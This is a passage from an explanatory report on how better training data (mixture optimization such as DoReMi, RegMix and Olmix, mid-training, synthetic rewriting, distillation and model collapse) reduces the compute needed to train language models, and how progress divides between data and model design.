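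Xie and colleagues average the weights over the whole run, discard the proxy, and train the large model on text sampled with the averaged weights. For the Pile, the share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model then reached the baseline's accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, a multiplier of about 2.6. The two small models used 8% as much compute as the full 8-billion-parameter run, and including this lowers the multiplier to about 2.2.

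But the Pile's default weights were a weak baseline, since its creators had chosen them by judgment. Xie and colleagues also tried DoReMi on the eight-source dataset for Google's GLaM model, whose developers had tuned the weights using benchmark results. DoReMi only matched the tuned weights, though it did so without using benchmark results. So it may save a lot of compute compared with roughly guessed weights, but almost none compared with carefully tuned ones.

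### RegMix: regression over many small runs

Liu and colleagues replace the single proxy with 512 tiny models, nominally of 1 million parameters, each trained on 1 billion tokens with a different random mixture. They record each model's loss on the Pile's web pages and fit a regression that predicts this loss from the mixture. The simplest version is linear:

loss = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + … + ωₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the share of source i. A version built from decision trees predicts better because it can represent interactions between sources. Predictions are so cheap that scoring a million candidate mixtures takes less than ten seconds of processor time. Liu and colleagues average the 100 candidates with the lowest predicted loss and use the result for the large model.

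With 1-billion-parameter models, this mixture scored 47.3% on average, compared with 46.8% for DoReMi's and 45.1% for the Pile's human-chosen one. The search took about a tenth of the compute that DoReMi needs. This tenfold saving applies to the search, which is a small part of the total for a large model, so it shouldn't be confused with a compute multiplier for training. (The comparison may also be unfair to DoReMi, because Liu and colleagues reused its published weights after removing five sources that were no longer available.)

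Training only on the Pile's web pages, without searching for a better mixture, did almost as well, scoring 46.8%. That was 1.7 of the 2.2 points that RegMix gained over the human mixture. The result is consistent with DoReMi's shift towards web text. Much of the measured gain from optimizing the Pile's mixture seems to come from reducing its large share of specialised text, at least on tests of common sense and reading. A different mixture could well do better on tests of code or mathematics.

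### Failed replications and stronger successors

The early methods did not hold up well when other researchers tested them. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested DoReMi, DoGE and two other methods on six combinations of sources, using models with 160 million parameters. On at least one combination, each method did worse than giving every source an equal share, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity. The measure was average perplexity across sources, which presumably favors equal shares, but the result still shows that the methods can make models worse.

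Chen, Hu and colleagues trace the failures to badly estimated numbers within a reasonable formula. They show that the methods all assume some version of a mixing law, such as

Lᵢ(p) = cᵢ + bᵢ exp(−Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on source i, pⱼ is the share of source j, and Aᵢⱼ measures how much training on source j helps with source i. Laws of this kind fit real training runs closely. But DoReMi implicitly sets Aᵢⱼ to zero whenever i and j differ, as if code never helped with Stack Exchange. DoReMi's weights are also unstable. The *DoGE* experiments gave very different weights after proxy runs of 10,000 and 50,000 steps.

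The strongest successor with a detailed public test is probably the method that Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, developed for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They train small models with 30 million parameters and fit a separate mixing law for each of 52 benchmark tasks. They recommend at least 3(m + 1) small runs for m sources, so 75 runs for 24 sources. The program then looks for the mixture with the best average prediction, with a penalty for straying far from the sources' natural proportions and a limit on repetition:

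pⱼ ≤ kNⱼ/R

Here Nⱼ is the number of tokens in source j, R is the length of the training run, and k is the number of passes allowed, usually 4.

In a controlled comparison of 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, the model with the optimized mixture needed about 20,000 steps to match the final performance of a model trained on natural proportions for 61,000 steps, a multiplier of 3.05. This multiplier comes from the best-performing search, and few developers would train on natural proportions. The search also required 272 small runs, which used about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is a quarter of the compute for one of the 1-billion-parameter runs, but it would be less than 0.1% of the compute for training a 7-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens.

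This gain depends on the size of the training run, because of the limit on repetition. With 50 billion tokens of good mathematics and at most four passes, mathematics can fill 20% of a run of 1 trillion tokens but only 3.3% of a run of 6 trillion. *LinMix* (2026), a newer method, also caps how far a source can exceed its natural share.

### Whether small models pick the right mixture for large ones

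RegMix depends on rank invariance, the assumption that mixtures rank in the same order in small and large models. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between their predictions from tiny models and the results of 1-billion-parameter models. When Chen, Murray and colleagues tested this more broadly, the correlation was only 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters and about 0.9 for 30 million. They also found from RegMix's code that its "1M" models had closer to 15 million parameters.

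How well small models rank mixtures also depends on what they are asked to predict. Liu and colleagues predicted loss on a single kind of web text, which is an easy case. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) confirms that models with 70 million parameters rank mixtures well by that measure, but finds them much less accurate when the ranking has to be right for several averages at once. Some developers now use far larger test runs. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training about 60 models of roughly 0.5 billion parameters on around 60 billion tokens each.

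The best mixture can also change with model size even when the rank correlation is high. Random mixtures include many bad ones, and experiments on a small model can identify those while still getting the optimum wrong. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) measured the optimum directly by mixing WikiText, which has only 117 million tokens, with web text from FineWeb and searching for the proportions that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. For runs of 3.74 billion tokens, the best share of WikiText was 15% for a model with 1.17 billion parameters and 35% for one with 124 million. The smallest model, with 30 million, did best with about 24 passes over WikiText, which works out to a share of 75%.

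The length of the run mattered just as much. In runs one sixteenth as long, the 1.17-billion-parameter model did best when trained on WikiText alone, which took about two passes through the data but would take 32 in the full run. Zhou and colleagues fixed most of this by also shrinking WikiText to a sixteenth of its size, so that the short run repeated it as often as the full run would. The error in the predicted share of WikiText fell from 85 percentage points to 10. Running the ordinary experiment at two short lengths and extrapolating gave an error of 9 points but used three times as many tokens. For the 30-million-parameter model, shrinking WikiText made the prediction worse. These are mostly single runs with two sources, and the objective was loss on the scarce source, so the best proportions may shift less in real mixtures.

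Other studies also find that the best mixture changes with scale. *AutoScale* (2024) projects that the best share of diverse web text grows as training gets longer, while *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) finds that larger models do best with more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) uses small runs to fit a law that accounts for scale, then uses the law to choose mixtures for 7-billion-parameter models. These mixtures beat both equal shares and the corpus's standard mixture. Small experiments can therefore find a good mixture for a large model, but copying the small model's best mixture is risky when good text is scarce.

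### Saving the best data for last

The mixtures discussed so far stay fixed throughout the training run, but many developers now change the mixture near the end, in a stage called mid-training. According to *Zamba* (2024), the first work to discuss such a schedule openly was MiniCPM, also from 2024, though others may have used one earlier without saying so.

The best time to train on high-quality text depends on the learning rate. Early in training, the rate is high and each step changes the model a lot, so it learns quickly but its parameters fluctuate. Developers lower the rate near the end so that the model settles, and what it learns then is less likely to be overwritten. A small collection of excellent text should therefore have more effect near the end than if it were spread over the whole run.

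*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the fully open OLMo 2 models were trained. At least 90% of the training compute goes to a corpus of 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of it from the web. For the remainder, the learning rate falls linearly to zero while the model trains on stricter selections of web pages, reference works, academic papers, instructions and mathematics. The mathematics collection has 10.7 billion tokens, most of them synthetic, and includes the training problems from the GSM8K benchmark. It would make up less than 0.3% of the text if spread over the whole corpus, but could make up to a fifth of a final stage of 50 billion tokens.

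Walsh and colleagues report that the new data in mid-training greatly improved results on many benchmarks. But comparing the model before and after mid-training doesn't isolate the effect of better text, because the learning rate also falls during this stage, and the team averages the parameters of models from several runs that use the text in different random orders. Mid-training and pretraining also interact. When the team compared learning rates, larger gains in mid-training were offset by losses in pretraining.

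### Data or recipe

A clean test would need at least four runs to cover every combination of with and without the better text and with and without the falling learning rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the better text alone has a multiplier of 1.3, the falling learning rate alone 1.2, and the two together 2. On a logarithmic scale, the text accounts for 38% of the gain if we add it first and 74% if we add it second. The order matters even on this scale because the better text helps more when the learning rate is falling.

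A gain from changing only the order of the training data is hard to classify. If two runs use the same documents but one trains on the best ones last, the gain would seem to belong to the model recipe, along with the optimizer and other schedules, because the corpus is identical. But developers publish their mid-training text as a separate dataset, so someone comparing datasets would count the same gain as better data. A study that shuffles each year's text into a single corpus before training would miss the gain from ordering.

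## Synthetic data and distillation

Filtering and mixing only select from existing text. Developers now also use language models to write some of the training text, called synthetic data. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers report heavy use of rewritten web text or gains from it.

A model can help train another model by rewriting existing pages, writing new texts on given topics, or acting as a teacher whose outputs the other model, the student, learns to imitate. This last method is called distillation. All three require compute for the first model, which most published estimates of compute savings leave out.

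### Where the information comes from

When a model rewrites a page, the facts come from the page and the model supplies the wording and format. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop's page for a Porsche part, where the product name appears three times among bits of menu text. A model rewrote the page as a Wikipedia-style article and, with a different prompt, as a list of questions and answers. Most of the facts survive, but one answer contradicts itself by describing the standard part's cooling area as 100% larger than the standard part's.

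When a model writes something new, the prompt supplies little more than a topic, and the facts come from the model's own training. Kang and colleagues asked a model for a textbook outline on the theme of a web page, such as a ten-chapter textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, and then for each chapter in turn. Microsoft's Phi series made this approach famous. According to *BeyondWeb*, the early Phi models had fewer than 2 billion parameters and were trained on a mixture of generated and web text. They outperformed models up to ten times larger and used a fraction of the training compute.

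In distillation, a student model learns directly from a teacher model. In the classic version, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information per token than ordinary text. Ordinary text only shows that the next word was "mug", while the probabilities also show that "cup" would have been nearly as good and "bridge" absurd. A student can also train on the teacher's written answers and reasoning, in which case distillation is hard to distinguish from synthetic data generation.

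Rewriting can also amount to generating new text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, expanded from 58,000 Wikipedia articles. That is about 1.4 million tokens per article, so most of the corpus must be restatement, reasoning or knowledge from the generating model.

### What rewriting saves

In the largest controlled study, Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model generated the synthetic text, which consisted of Wikipedia-style rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites and textbooks. The team measured loss on 14 kinds of English text from the Pile and on WikiText-103.

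Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on the raw web. But a mixture of one third rewrites and two thirds web text reached the same loss with 5 to 10 times less training at the larger data budgets. A mixture with two thirds rewrites did about as well, slightly better in long runs and slightly worse in large models. In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was around 30% at every scale. For question-and-answer rewrites, the best share fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in larger ones.

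It isn't obvious why a mixture of synthetic and raw web text should work better than either alone. Kang and colleagues counted words and found that the synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary, and that words common in the test text but rare in training caused high loss. Raw web text fills some of these gaps. But raw web text alone did not give the best results, even though its word frequencies were closest to those of the test text, so cleaner text must also help.

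The 5- to 10-fold saving from rewriting is relative to unfiltered text. In the DataComp-LM experiments, filtering alone gave a multiplier of about 9 over lightly cleaned Common Crawl, so a developer who already filters should expect much less from rewriting.

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) introduced WRAP, a method in which a 7-billion-parameter model rewrites pages from C4 and a student model trains on equal parts original and rewritten text. It reports that students with 1.3 billion parameters needed about 3 times less compute. C4 is noisy, though, and when *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) compared WRAP with strictly filtered text, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a Core score of 35.4 with the filtered text and 34.0 with WRAP.

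Yu and Xiong's own method did better. They trained a 1-billion-parameter rewriter by reinforcement learning, with one reward for quality and others for keeping the page's meaning, structure and length. The baseline model made about four passes over 14.4 billion tokens, the best tenth of a large pool. Adding an equal amount of rewritten text, with the training length unchanged, raised the Core score to 36.7. The baseline reached only 35.6 after training 1.5 times as long, so the multiplier is more than 1.5.

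DatologyAI reports much larger savings for the rewriting in *BeyondWeb*, which is part of the product it sells. Its 8-billion-parameter model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, and 66.2 billion to match one trained on a mixture that included the rewritten text from *Nemotron-CC*. But the company rewrote pages from a filtered subset of DCLM's corpus, so the savings over RedPajama also include the effect of better source pages.

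| Study | Student and training length | Compared with | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | up to 3B parameters, up to 200B tokens | unfiltered Common Crawl | 5–10 |
| *BeyondWeb* (vendor) | 8B, 180B tokens | RedPajama | 7.7 |
| Maini and colleagues | 1.3B, up to 300B tokens | C4 | about 3 |
| *BeyondWeb* (vendor) | 8B, 180B tokens | rewritten text from Nemotron-CC | 2.7 |
| Yu and Xiong | 2.8B, 56B tokens | strictly filtered web, repeated | over 1.5 |

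None of these multipliers includes the compute for rewriting.

### Which pages and which formats

Rewriting can recover some of what filters throw away. In *Nemotron-CC*, Nvidia used a 12-billion-parameter model to turn 403 billion tokens of low-quality pages into 336 billion tokens of cleaner prose. The model also produced 1.5 trillion tokens from 451 billion tokens of high-quality pages, using five prompts so that each page appeared in several forms. In Yu and Xiong's experiment, almost two thirds of the rewrites that passed the quality filter came from pages that had failed it. Rewriting good pages still gives better results. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them good web text. The average score was 45.6% when the other half was ordinary web text, 48.6% when it was rewritten ordinary text, and 49.2% when it was rewritten good text.

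The format of the rewrite seems to matter more than its style. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen rewriting prompts by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Half the training text was rewritten and half was web pages with high educational scores. The team, mostly from the AI company Hugging Face, included its own prompts in the comparison. Training on DCLM-Baseline, which is well-filtered web text without any rewriting, gave an average score of 13.8 across 12 benchmarks. Wikipedia-style paraphrases did worse, at 13.1. Turning pages into tutorials gave 14.3, lists of frequently asked questions 14.5, tables 14.8, and mathematical word problems 15.3.

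These models also did worse with synthetic text alone, though the drop ranged from 0.1 points for word problems to 2.0 for tutorials. The best mix was 60% to 80% synthetic, about twice the share Kang and colleagues found. The difference is probably partly because Kang and colleagues tested prediction of many kinds of prose, which is harder for models trained on a narrow corpus, while training on text that looks like questions and answers helps on a question-answering benchmark. With the table format, the score on SQuAD, a reading test, rose by 19 points, while the HellaSwag score fell from 9.3 to 7.7.

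*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) studies training when human text is scarce. Its models, with 400 million to 2 billion parameters, had a tenth of the usual number of distinct tokens. A rewriter put this text into new forms and was updated during training to target what the model had not yet learned. This yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the original text.

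### Generated textbooks

The evidence for synthetic text written from scratch is weaker. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on synthetic textbooks had clearly higher loss than models trained on the raw web, and a mixture with two thirds textbooks was also worse. A mixture with one third textbooks had lower loss than the raw web after about 20 billion tokens, but this advantage shrank as models got larger. In small runs, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

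DatologyAI tested whether generated textbooks help because they contain knowledge from a large model. It compared Cosmopedia, an open corpus of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories, with plain summaries of web pages written by a smaller model. Each made up half of the training tokens in its own 20-billion-token run for a 1-billion-parameter student. The student averaged 47.1% with Cosmopedia, 46.7% with the summaries and 45.5% with no synthetic text. Most of the gain can therefore come from condensing existing text, without a large model's knowledge.

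These experiments are weak evidence against Phi, because none of them used its training text and loss on general prose is a poor test of the reasoning skills its developers wanted. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of the later Phi-4 argue that generated text helps reasoning most in long training runs, where more web text adds little, and they acknowledge that it can increase made-up facts. But Phi's early results are hard to convert into a compute multiplier. Maini and colleagues describe the generation process as largely opaque and point out that the benefit could have come from choosing topics close to the tests. The process also used billions of tokens from GPT-3.5, whose training compute isn't included in Phi's total.

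### Counting the rewriter's compute

A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, against six for each token in training. Suppose a rewriter with G parameters produces a share s of the text for a student with N parameters, and each rewrite is as long as its source. The rewriter then reads and writes sD tokens, where D is the length of the student's training run, so

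rewriting compute / training compute = 4G·sD / 6ND = (2/3) · s · G/N

The overhead depends on the relative size of the two models. For WRAP, with G = 7 billion, N = 1.3 billion and s = 1/2, it is 1.8. Training the student on 300 billion tokens of ordinary text takes about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and a threefold reduction lowers this to 0.8 × 10²¹. But rewriting 50 billion tokens adds 1.4 × 10²¹. The total is then 2.2 × 10²¹, so the multiplier falls from 3 to about 1.1. If ten such students share the rewritten text, it rises to about 2.5.

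Yu and Xiong's saving shrinks less when the rewriter's compute is included. Their rewriter used roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to process a pool of 144 billion tokens, most of which they then discarded. Training the student took another 9 × 10²⁰. The total of 1.5 × 10²¹, which excludes the reinforcement learning for the rewriter, is about what the longer baseline run used, and the student with rewritten text still scored a point higher. With a 70-billion-parameter rewriter, processing the same pool would have taken about 43 times as much compute as training the student.

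Small rewriters work well, which limits the compute that rewriting requires. Kang and colleagues got better results from an 8-billion-parameter rewriter than from a 3-billion-parameter one, but no further improvement with 70 billion. Niklaus and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter rewriter was good enough, and that a 27-billion-parameter one scored slightly lower (14.8 against 15.3). They estimate that rewriting 486 billion tokens with their small model took 14,700 H100 hours, while an earlier project called ReWire needed about 352,000 hours to rewrite 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model. One of the largest competition runs in DataComp-LM takes 7,300 hours, so the small rewriter used about as many GPU hours as two such runs, and the large one about as many as 48.

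The overhead is very small for the largest models. If a 1-billion-parameter model rewrites 30% of the training text for a 70-billion-parameter student, the formula gives an overhead of 0.3% of the student's training compute.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Distillation usually starts from a teacher larger than the student, so the omitted compute is larger too. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's early language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of BERT's training compute. Taken at face value, this is a compute multiplier of about 33.

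But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT. Set the compute for training BERT to 1, and assume that the 3% covers only the student. The teacher also has to process the student's training text, which takes two operations per parameter and token. The student has 0.6 times as many parameters and needs six operations for each, or 3.6 on the teacher's scale. The teacher's outputs therefore cost 2/3.6 of the student's training, or about 0.017. If n students share the teacher and its stored outputs, the multiplier for each is

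1 / (0.03 + (1 + 0.017)/n)

If BERT would have been trained anyway, we can leave out the 1 and count only its outputs.

| Students | Counting only the teacher's outputs | Counting the teacher's training too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 33 | 25 |

With a single student and all compute counted, the multiplier is below 1. Training BERT just to get DistilBERT would take more compute than training BERT alone and produce a slightly worse model, though one that takes less compute to run, which is often the reason for distilling. When a hundred students share the teacher's training compute, most of the apparent saving is real.

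Even 33 is too high as a starting point, because a compute multiplier compares models of equal performance, and the distilled model reaches only 97% of BERT's. The last few percent tend to take a lot of compute. If ordinary training could reach 97% of BERT's performance with a fifth of BERT's compute (an invented figure), the multiplier before counting the teacher would be 0.2/0.03, or about 7.

The right column depends on the question. A company deciding whether to distil a model it already owns should ignore the compute used to train that model. Someone asking how much less compute the whole field needs for a given capability should include the teacher's training compute, divided among everything the teacher was used for. The student's share is small when the teacher is a popular open model, but it makes up most of the student's total compute when the teacher is a large model built mainly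 to teach that one student.

### Why distillation helps followers more

A better optimizer lets a developer with the largest computers train a more capable model than any before it, but distillation generally doesn't, because it requires an existing teacher model. Ho points out that if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOPs, distillation can reproduce that model's capabilities with less compute, but it doesn't show how to get more capability from another 10²⁵ FLOPs. Distillation helps developers behind the frontier most. Ho suggests that it may partly explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute.

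One possible exception is o3, which Ho thinks there is some chance OpenAI partly distilled from the larger GPT-4.5. If so, a leading developer used distillation for a leading model, after paying to train the teacher. The argument also applies less to rewriting, where the facts come from the original page and the rewriter can be weaker than the student. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, students with 6.2 billion parameters scored 16.9 when trained on text from a 1-billion-parameter rewriter and 16.7 when trained on text from a 27-billion-parameter one. If the students were mainly absorbing the rewriter's abilities, the larger rewriter should have helped more.

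Distilled models raise estimates of yearly software progress, so some studies, including the Rosetta Stone study, leave them out. That makes sense for measuring progress at the frontier, but not for measuring how little compute followers need to reach last year's level, because distilled models are the most relevant evidence for that.

Distilled models and synthetic data are also hard to exclude reliably. Developers don't always say what they trained on, and a pretraining corpus may contain a large amount of model-written text without anyone calling the resulting model distilled. Ho notes that some studies still find very fast progress after trying to exclude both, which is one reason he isn't sure that data explains most of the gains. But because these exclusions are so unreliable, that finding is only weak evidence against the role of synthetic text.

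### Model collapse

If models learn from text written by models, errors could build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed this in an experiment where each model trained on its predecessor's text. The models got worse with every round and lost rare content first. In this experiment, synthetic text replaced all or nearly all of the human text, and nobody selected the better outputs.

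A model that only has to learn an average shows why the first assumption matters. It estimates the average from a batch of human samples, with an expected squared error of v. It then produces a new batch of the same size around its own estimate, and the next model averages only that batch. Each round adds a fresh error of v, so after k rounds the error is kv and keeps growing. Now suppose that every model averages all the batches so far, including the human one. The newest batch is only 1/k of the pool, so it moves the estimate by 1/k of its own error, and the total is

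v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which never exceeds 1.65v. After ten rounds the error is 10v with replacement and 1.55v with accumulation.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) derived the same kind of limit for linear regression and saw the same difference between replacing and accumulating text in small language models. They assume that the human text stays in the pool and that the pool keeps growing, so each round takes more compute. Accumulating data also only limits the damage. In the example with the average, synthetic samples never improve the estimate because they add no new information.

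Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) concluded, more pessimistically, that even 1% synthetic text can do harm in a single round of training. Kang and colleagues point out that the theory behind this conclusion uses simplified regression models, and that the experiment used a model with 124 million parameters trained on children's stories. In their own much larger runs, Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rewritten text, but synthetic textbooks raised the loss roughly as the theory predicts. These runs also covered only one round, and they compared synthetic text with unfiltered web text, so an improvement in quality could have hidden a smaller loss of variety.

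In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues argue that checking outputs before training on them can prevent a decline in model quality, provided the checker can tell good outputs from bad ones. The check adds information that the generator didn't have. The clearest examples are in mathematics and programming, where a program can test answers and discard the wrong ones. For ordinary prose, the checker is usually another model that scores quality, and it could easily pass a fluent answer that contains a factual error.

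Strict checks can also make text too uniform. Niklaus and colleagues had two small models turn pages into mathematical word problems. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each model, every text from Alibaba's Qwen 3 contained a problem and a solution, while only 68% of those from Hugging Face's SmolLM2 had a complete solution. Student models nevertheless learned more from SmolLM2's text. In a larger sample of 10,000, more than three quarters of Qwen 3's outputs began exactly the same way, while SmolLM2 produced nearly 1,900 different openings.

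## Dividing the total gain between data and model design

The experiments on filtering, mixing and rewriting measure how much compute a particular change to the training text saves. They don't show what share of all software progress came from data, because that also depends on how much model design improved over the same years. In August 2025, Beren Millidge argued that data's share is large. He relied more on his experience than on measurements, and described his evidence as "theoretically just vibes". He also proposed an experiment that could test the claim.

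### Millidge's argument

Millidge thinks few recent design changes have had a massive effect. He names mid-training and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as the main exceptions, and says both depend heavily on the right data. He thinks better data matters far more than smaller changes such as Muon, a new optimizer.

His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model family from Alibaba. He says its architecture and training setup are practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but it performs vastly better. He attributes almost all of the difference to a bigger corpus that is much closer to the skills developers test. He also expects that a model the size of GPT-4 trained on GPT-3's corpus would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, even if that corpus were enlarged to the size of GPT-4's. Nobody has released such a model, so people can easily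 mistake the improvement from data for an effect of scale. As further evidence, he points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each have revenue of around $1 billion.

The Qwen3 example is weak evidence because a bigger corpus usually means more training compute, so some of the difference comes from ordinary scaling. Spending on labelled data shows that developers think the data is worth buying, but that spending can't be converted into a compute multiplier.

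Other comparisons between finished models are just as ambiguous. In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of the compute. The reader presented this as a large gain unrelated to distillation or synthetic data. The post's author, Steven Byrnes, replied that Gopher's corpus contained about 20 times as much text from books. Better data could explain the gap, but so could unpublished know-how at DeepMind, Gopher's developer.

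Millidge proposes an experiment that would avoid this problem. He suggests fixing the compute and training both a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on 2022 data (the Pile) and on 2025 data (Qwen3's training set). A recipe is everything in a training run except data and compute, such as the architecture, optimizer and schedules. His bet is "very substantially on the datasets".

### The crossed experiment

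Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment in September 2026, using seven recipes and seven corpora from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the corpora from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

The researchers trained models with five amounts of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. For each combination of recipe, corpus and compute, they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. They compared these models' scores on the ten OLMES benchmarks. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest runs would have about 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText is large enough to train them without repeating text.

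An unsuitable learning rate can make an old recipe look worse than it is. To limit this, Patel and Han tried a range of learning rates at five combinations of model size and training length, then fitted a formula to predict the best rate for other runs. For OLMo-2, they used the settings its developers had published for small models. They used the same tokenizer and batch size for all runs, limited context to at most 2,048 tokens, and repeated the runs behind the scaling curves with at least three random seeds.

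Each multiplier is the compute used with the older corpus or recipe, divided by the least compute with which the newer one reaches the same score. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0× for data and 3.7× for recipes. Replacing OpenWebText with Ultra-FineWeb therefore cut the compute needed for the same score from 10¹⁹ FLOPs to about 8 × 10¹⁷.

Progress was uneven from year to year, and the Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile's creators had aimed for variety and included medical papers, patents and parliamentary proceedings. Patel and Han suspect that much of this text does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They also had to extrapolate to get the Pile's multiplier. Still, using the Pile as the older corpus, as Millidge suggested, would probably have raised the gain from data above 12×, and over a shorter period.

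The recipe from GPT-NeoX also did slightly worse than GPT-2's at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, although it did better with less compute and had lower loss on FineWeb-Edu. This may just be noise in the benchmarks, but it shows a recipe can improve on one measure and not on another.

### What the experiment leaves out

Patel and Han list several reasons why their figure for recipes may be too low. Their runs all use the same tokenizer, which rules out any gain from better tokenizers, and a short context, which hides improvements that help with long texts. Some design changes reduce the compute or memory needed to run a finished model, which doesn't affect a training multiplier. Others prevent large training runs from becoming unstable, which matters little for small models.

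They think the main value of better recipes may have been making larger training runs possible. If a 2019 recipe breaks down at the scale of a modern training run, the compute multiplier is undefined there, because no amount of compute would let the old recipe match a modern one's performance.

The method also excludes the gain from the Chinchilla correction. It searches for the best balance of parameters and tokens for every recipe, so the GPT-2 recipe benefits from a discovery made three years after its release. This makes sense for comparing architectures and optimizers, but it leaves out one of the largest known improvements in how developers use compute.

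The figure for data is incomplete too, since the experiment didn't test synthetic data, text written by paid experts or new private sources. Patel and Han also note that other benchmarks could give very different results, and that careful filtering may help large models less than small ones.

### From multipliers to shares

Patel and Han summarise their result as 3.24× more efficiency gain from data than from models. This is 12.0 divided by 3.7. It doesn't mean that data contributed 3.24 times as much, because compute multipliers combine by multiplication. On a logarithmic scale, data's share is

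log 12.0 / (log 12.0 + log 3.7) = 66%

so data contributed about twice as much as recipes.

This calculation assumes that the two gains multiply, which would make the total about 44×. But Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and corpus with the 2025 recipe and corpus and found a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. The gain from data alone was 1.51× a year, so upgrading the recipe seems to have added little once the corpus was new.

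Patel and Han's choice of compute range doesn't explain the shortfall. With a gain of 44×, the 2025 combination would need 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to match the 2019 combination at 10¹⁹, which is still above the smallest runs they tested. Noise could explain part of the shortfall. If the errors in the three yearly rates are independent, the shortfall is about 2.4 standard deviations, but Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty for recipes to be larger than their error bars.

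If the shortfall is real, data's share depends on which improvement we credit first. Suppose that the 12.0× for data was measured with the 2019 recipe, and the 3.7× for recipes on the 2019 corpus. The two orders then give:

| Order | Gain from data | Gain from recipe | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New corpus first | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
| New recipe first | 4.0× | 3.7× | 52% |

In each row, the gains multiply to about 15×. The Shapley value is a common way to avoid choosing an order, because it averages each contribution over all possible orders. Here, data's share of the total gain is (92% + 52%) / 2, or about 72%. Moving the gains from data and recipes to opposite ends of their one-standard-deviation intervals, with the total fixed, puts this share between 63% and 81%.

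Patel and Han don't say in the text of their write-up which recipe they held fixed when comparing corpora, or which corpus they held fixed when comparing recipes. If they held the 2025 versions fixed in both comparisons, the two shares are still 52% and 92%, but each applies to the opposite order. If they used the 2019 recipe to compare corpora and the 2025 corpus to compare recipes, the two steps would lead directly from the old combination to the new one. The product of the two multipliers should then equal the joint gain at the same level of performance, so the gap between 44× and 15× would have to come from noise or from reading the multipliers at different scores.

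Patel and Han say that the gains from the recipe and the corpus are mostly independent. They ran each of the 49 combinations of recipe and corpus once, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. A statistical model that adds an effect for the recipe and an effect for the corpus explains 88% of the variance in scores. Interactions and noise account for the remaining 12%.

That is a weak test of independence. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the compute multiplier, and the 2019 recipe and corpus together score 0, then the newest recipe alone scores 1.31, the newest corpus alone 2.48, and both together 2.71 (the natural logarithms of 3.7, 12.0 and 15). If the gains were independent, the combined score would be 3.79, yet an additive model still explains 94% of the variance in these four scores. An additive fit of 88% is therefore compatible with a combined gain only a third as large as independence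 would imply.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which design changes account for the total efficiency gain of about 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They attribute most efficiency progress to model design, but they trained all their models on C4, so their experiments can't detect any gain from better data.

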